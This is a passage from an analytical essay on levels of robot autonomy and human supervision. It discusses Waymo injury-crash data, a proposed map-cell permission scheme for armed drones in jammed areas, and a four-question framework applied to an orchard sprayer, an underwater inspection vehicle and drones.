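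These results are due mainly to the driving software. An easy service area would also lower the benchmark, because human drivers would do well there too. A geofence also can't prevent a crash at an intersection inside it. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

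Waymo's self-driving cars had 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had, though they may still be poor at reading a cyclist's intentions. Evidently a car can avoid most cyclists without understanding them, which overturns one of Schraagen's arguments for human judgement. Schraagen considered self-driving cars far from capable of the coordination human drivers manage, as when a driver with the right of way waits because an approaching cyclist is going fast and avoiding eye contact.

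These results apply only within the service's operating limits. The company chooses the cities and streets, so the same crash rate may not hold on an unmapped mountain road. If a service closes during an ice storm, its cars avoid icy miles that the human average includes. The evidence covers only one company because, according to IIHS, the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

The data don't quite allow a direct comparison between bounded autonomy and direct supervision. Another 25 of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising the automation, but IIHS doesn't give the mileage for those trips, so its figures aren't enough to tell whether the supervisor made the car safer.

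### Drones in jammed areas

Direct supervision depends on a communications link, which an enemy may deliberately cut in war. Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that approving every attack individually requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. In Ukraine, one commander describes a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts operators off from their drones. Operators' involvement often ends when the drone locks on to a target, hundreds of metres before impact. Even where the link survives, operators report that attacks come too fast for meaningful review.

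Carey accepts that human approval is sometimes possible. For example, radio jamming can't disrupt the link to a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable. But he argues that an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds isn't exercising judgement, and that commanders should make the important decisions earlier.

Under the proposal, testers first certify how reliably each type of drone can carry out each program, which sets the classes of target the drone may attack, the rules it follows and how much it may do alone. Commanders then divide the map into cells, classify each by risk, and set the highest level of autonomy allowed in each and the hours it applies. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified drone could attack a defined class of target without approval until the time runs out. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so,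 and any other would need a person's approval.

The drone carries the map and a clock, so it changes its behaviour at a boundary or a set time without receiving a message. When it leaves a cell or its permission expires, it falls back to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new permission. The system also records who drew each boundary and when. If an attack goes wrong, investigators can ask whether the cell was classified correctly and whether the drone's rating was justified.

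This resembles the orchard's operating limits, with much higher stakes. Armies already do parts of it. They set times when an area may be attacked, and they mark places where nobody may fire. On warships with the Aegis defence system, commanders choose a set of rules in advance instead of approving each interception. Carey offers no trial of the combined scheme, so the argument for it depends on these precedents and on the weakness of the alternative.

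The most serious objection is that a cell can stop being safe after the drone has left. Somebody walking at 5 km/h crosses a one-kilometre cell in 12 minutes, and a car at 60 km/h crosses it in one minute. Carey rejects changing a drone's program in flight because the link may be down, but a jammed link also prevents corrections to the map. Shorter permissions reduce the danger, but they leave the drone less time to find anything. A commander would also have to renew them more often, which brings back some of the workload the scheme was meant to remove.

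Navigation gets worse too. Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position from its own motion, but the error grows. Suppose it grows by 10 metres a minute. After 20 minutes the drone needs a 200-metre buffer inside every boundary, and in a square cell one kilometre wide that leaves

(1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 36%

of the area. After 50 minutes nothing is left. Carey's answer is to deny autonomy to any drone whose position error is too large for the cell, which is right, but it could rule out many small, cheap drones on longer flights.

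Like the shipboard guns, a drone in the right cell can operate within all its settings and still select the wrong target. Schraagen warns that searching for a general class of target increases the risk of false identification, and quotes another contributor's argument that AI needs large amounts of data and stable human judgements, which war tends to destroy. A rating from a test range may be of little use after the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage.

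The scheme also provides only half of the record that bounded autonomy requires. An attack drone usually destroys itself, and jamming may stop it from sending its log first. Investigators would then know what the commander authorised but not what the drone detected. They could hold the commander to account for a badly drawn cell, but they couldn't find out why the software classified a tractor as a tank, so the next drone may make the same mistake.

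Finally, commanders under pressure have a reason to call a map cell low-risk. Carey accepts that there will always be a trade-off between danger to civilians and military advantage, and that keeping the map correct is the main task. The proposal improves on approvals that nobody has time to consider, but it is convincing only where a cell's description will stay true for as long as the permission lasts, as in a stretch of open sea that people are watching remotely.

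### Four questions for choosing an arrangement

It is a mistake to choose one arrangement for a whole robot, because opening a valve and crossing a road can call for different ones. For each kind of action, the people responsible should ask these questions in order:

1. **Can the harm be undone?** If somebody can put the mistake right before it gets worse, let the robot act within its limits and review the log often enough to catch the mistake in time. The remaining questions are for harm that nobody can undo.
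2. **How much warning precedes it?** Compare the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm with the time a person needs to notice, understand and respond. A robot that can wait safely before acting has as much warning as it needs.
3. **Is the link reliable?** If it is, and the warning is long enough, have a person approve the action or watch it. If either is missing, a supervisor can't be the main protection.
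4. **Can people describe the dangerous conditions beforehand?** If so, and the robot can measure them, set a limit that rules the action out in those conditions, and test it. If not, the robot shouldn't take the action.

The one exception to the last answer is a mission on which the robot itself is all that anybody stands to lose. Full autonomy is then reasonable. The answers for three machines might look like this:

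| Action | Undo it? | Warning | Link | Describe it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprayer treats or skips a tree | Yes, within days | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Limits and log |
| Sprayer drives towards the stream | No | 1.6 seconds | Poor | Yes | Hard limit and a physical bank |
| Sprayer enters a new block | Not always | Ample, as it can wait | Good at the gate | Partly | A person approves |
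| Underwater vehicle photographs a weld | Yes, by diving again | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Limits and log |
| Underwater vehicle enters a narrow gap | Not always | Seconds | Good only with a cable | Partly | A person watches by cable, or it stays out |
| Drone photographs a jammed area | Usually | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Limits, log and a return without radio |
| Drone attacks in a jammed area | No | Seconds | None | Rarely | Hard limits in the few cells that qualify; otherwise no attack |

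For the sprayer, the answers to these questions mostly support the farm's existing arrangement. At full speed, the sprayer crosses the 2.35-metre buffer in 1.6 seconds, and no operator with other machines to look after can respond that quickly. But before entering a new block, it can wait at the gate for ten minutes without harming anything, so a person may as well check first that nobody is pruning there.

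The walker on the footpath is the hardest case. The harm may be permanent, there may be little warning, and nobody can list all the ways a person might step out from behind a tree. The farm can still identify where this might happen. It can forbid spraying in the rows beside the path unless somebody has closed the path, and keep the detector as a backup.

An underwater inspection vehicle has a worse communication link than an orchard robot. Radio hardly travels through seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second. At a distance of 3 km, a message and its reply take at least four seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 1 m/s covers 4 metres. Sound also carries too little data for good live video. A supervisor on the surface can therefore change the plan but can't steer the vehicle around a pipe.

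An underwater vehicle needs little direct supervision to take routine photographs of an oil platform's legs. Engineers can use drawings of the structure to set a minimum distance from it, and the vehicle can dive again if the pictures are blurred. However, the drawings don't show lost fishing nets, and currents near the legs can change. For close work, the operator can attach a cable, which restores direct supervision but may get caught. Floating to the surface is a sensible fallback in open water, but underneath the platform the vehicle should first back out the way it came.

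The owners of a vehicle exploring under an ice shelf can let it choose its own route because they risk losing only the vehicle. They couldn't do so if it carried a toxic fuel into a protected habitat.

How much autonomy a drone should have in a jammed area depends on what it carries. A survey drone that photographs the wrong field wastes a flight. It needs a boundary, a time limit and a way home that doesn't depend on radio or satellites. People can examine the pictures and the log when it lands.

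An armed drone fails the first three questions, so whether it may attack without approval depends on the fourth. The limit "no civilians in this cell" is easy to write, but the drone can't reliably check it. Unless the commander has good reason to expect the cell to stay free of civilians, the drone shouldn't attack there without a person's approval, even if the jamming means it can't attack at all.
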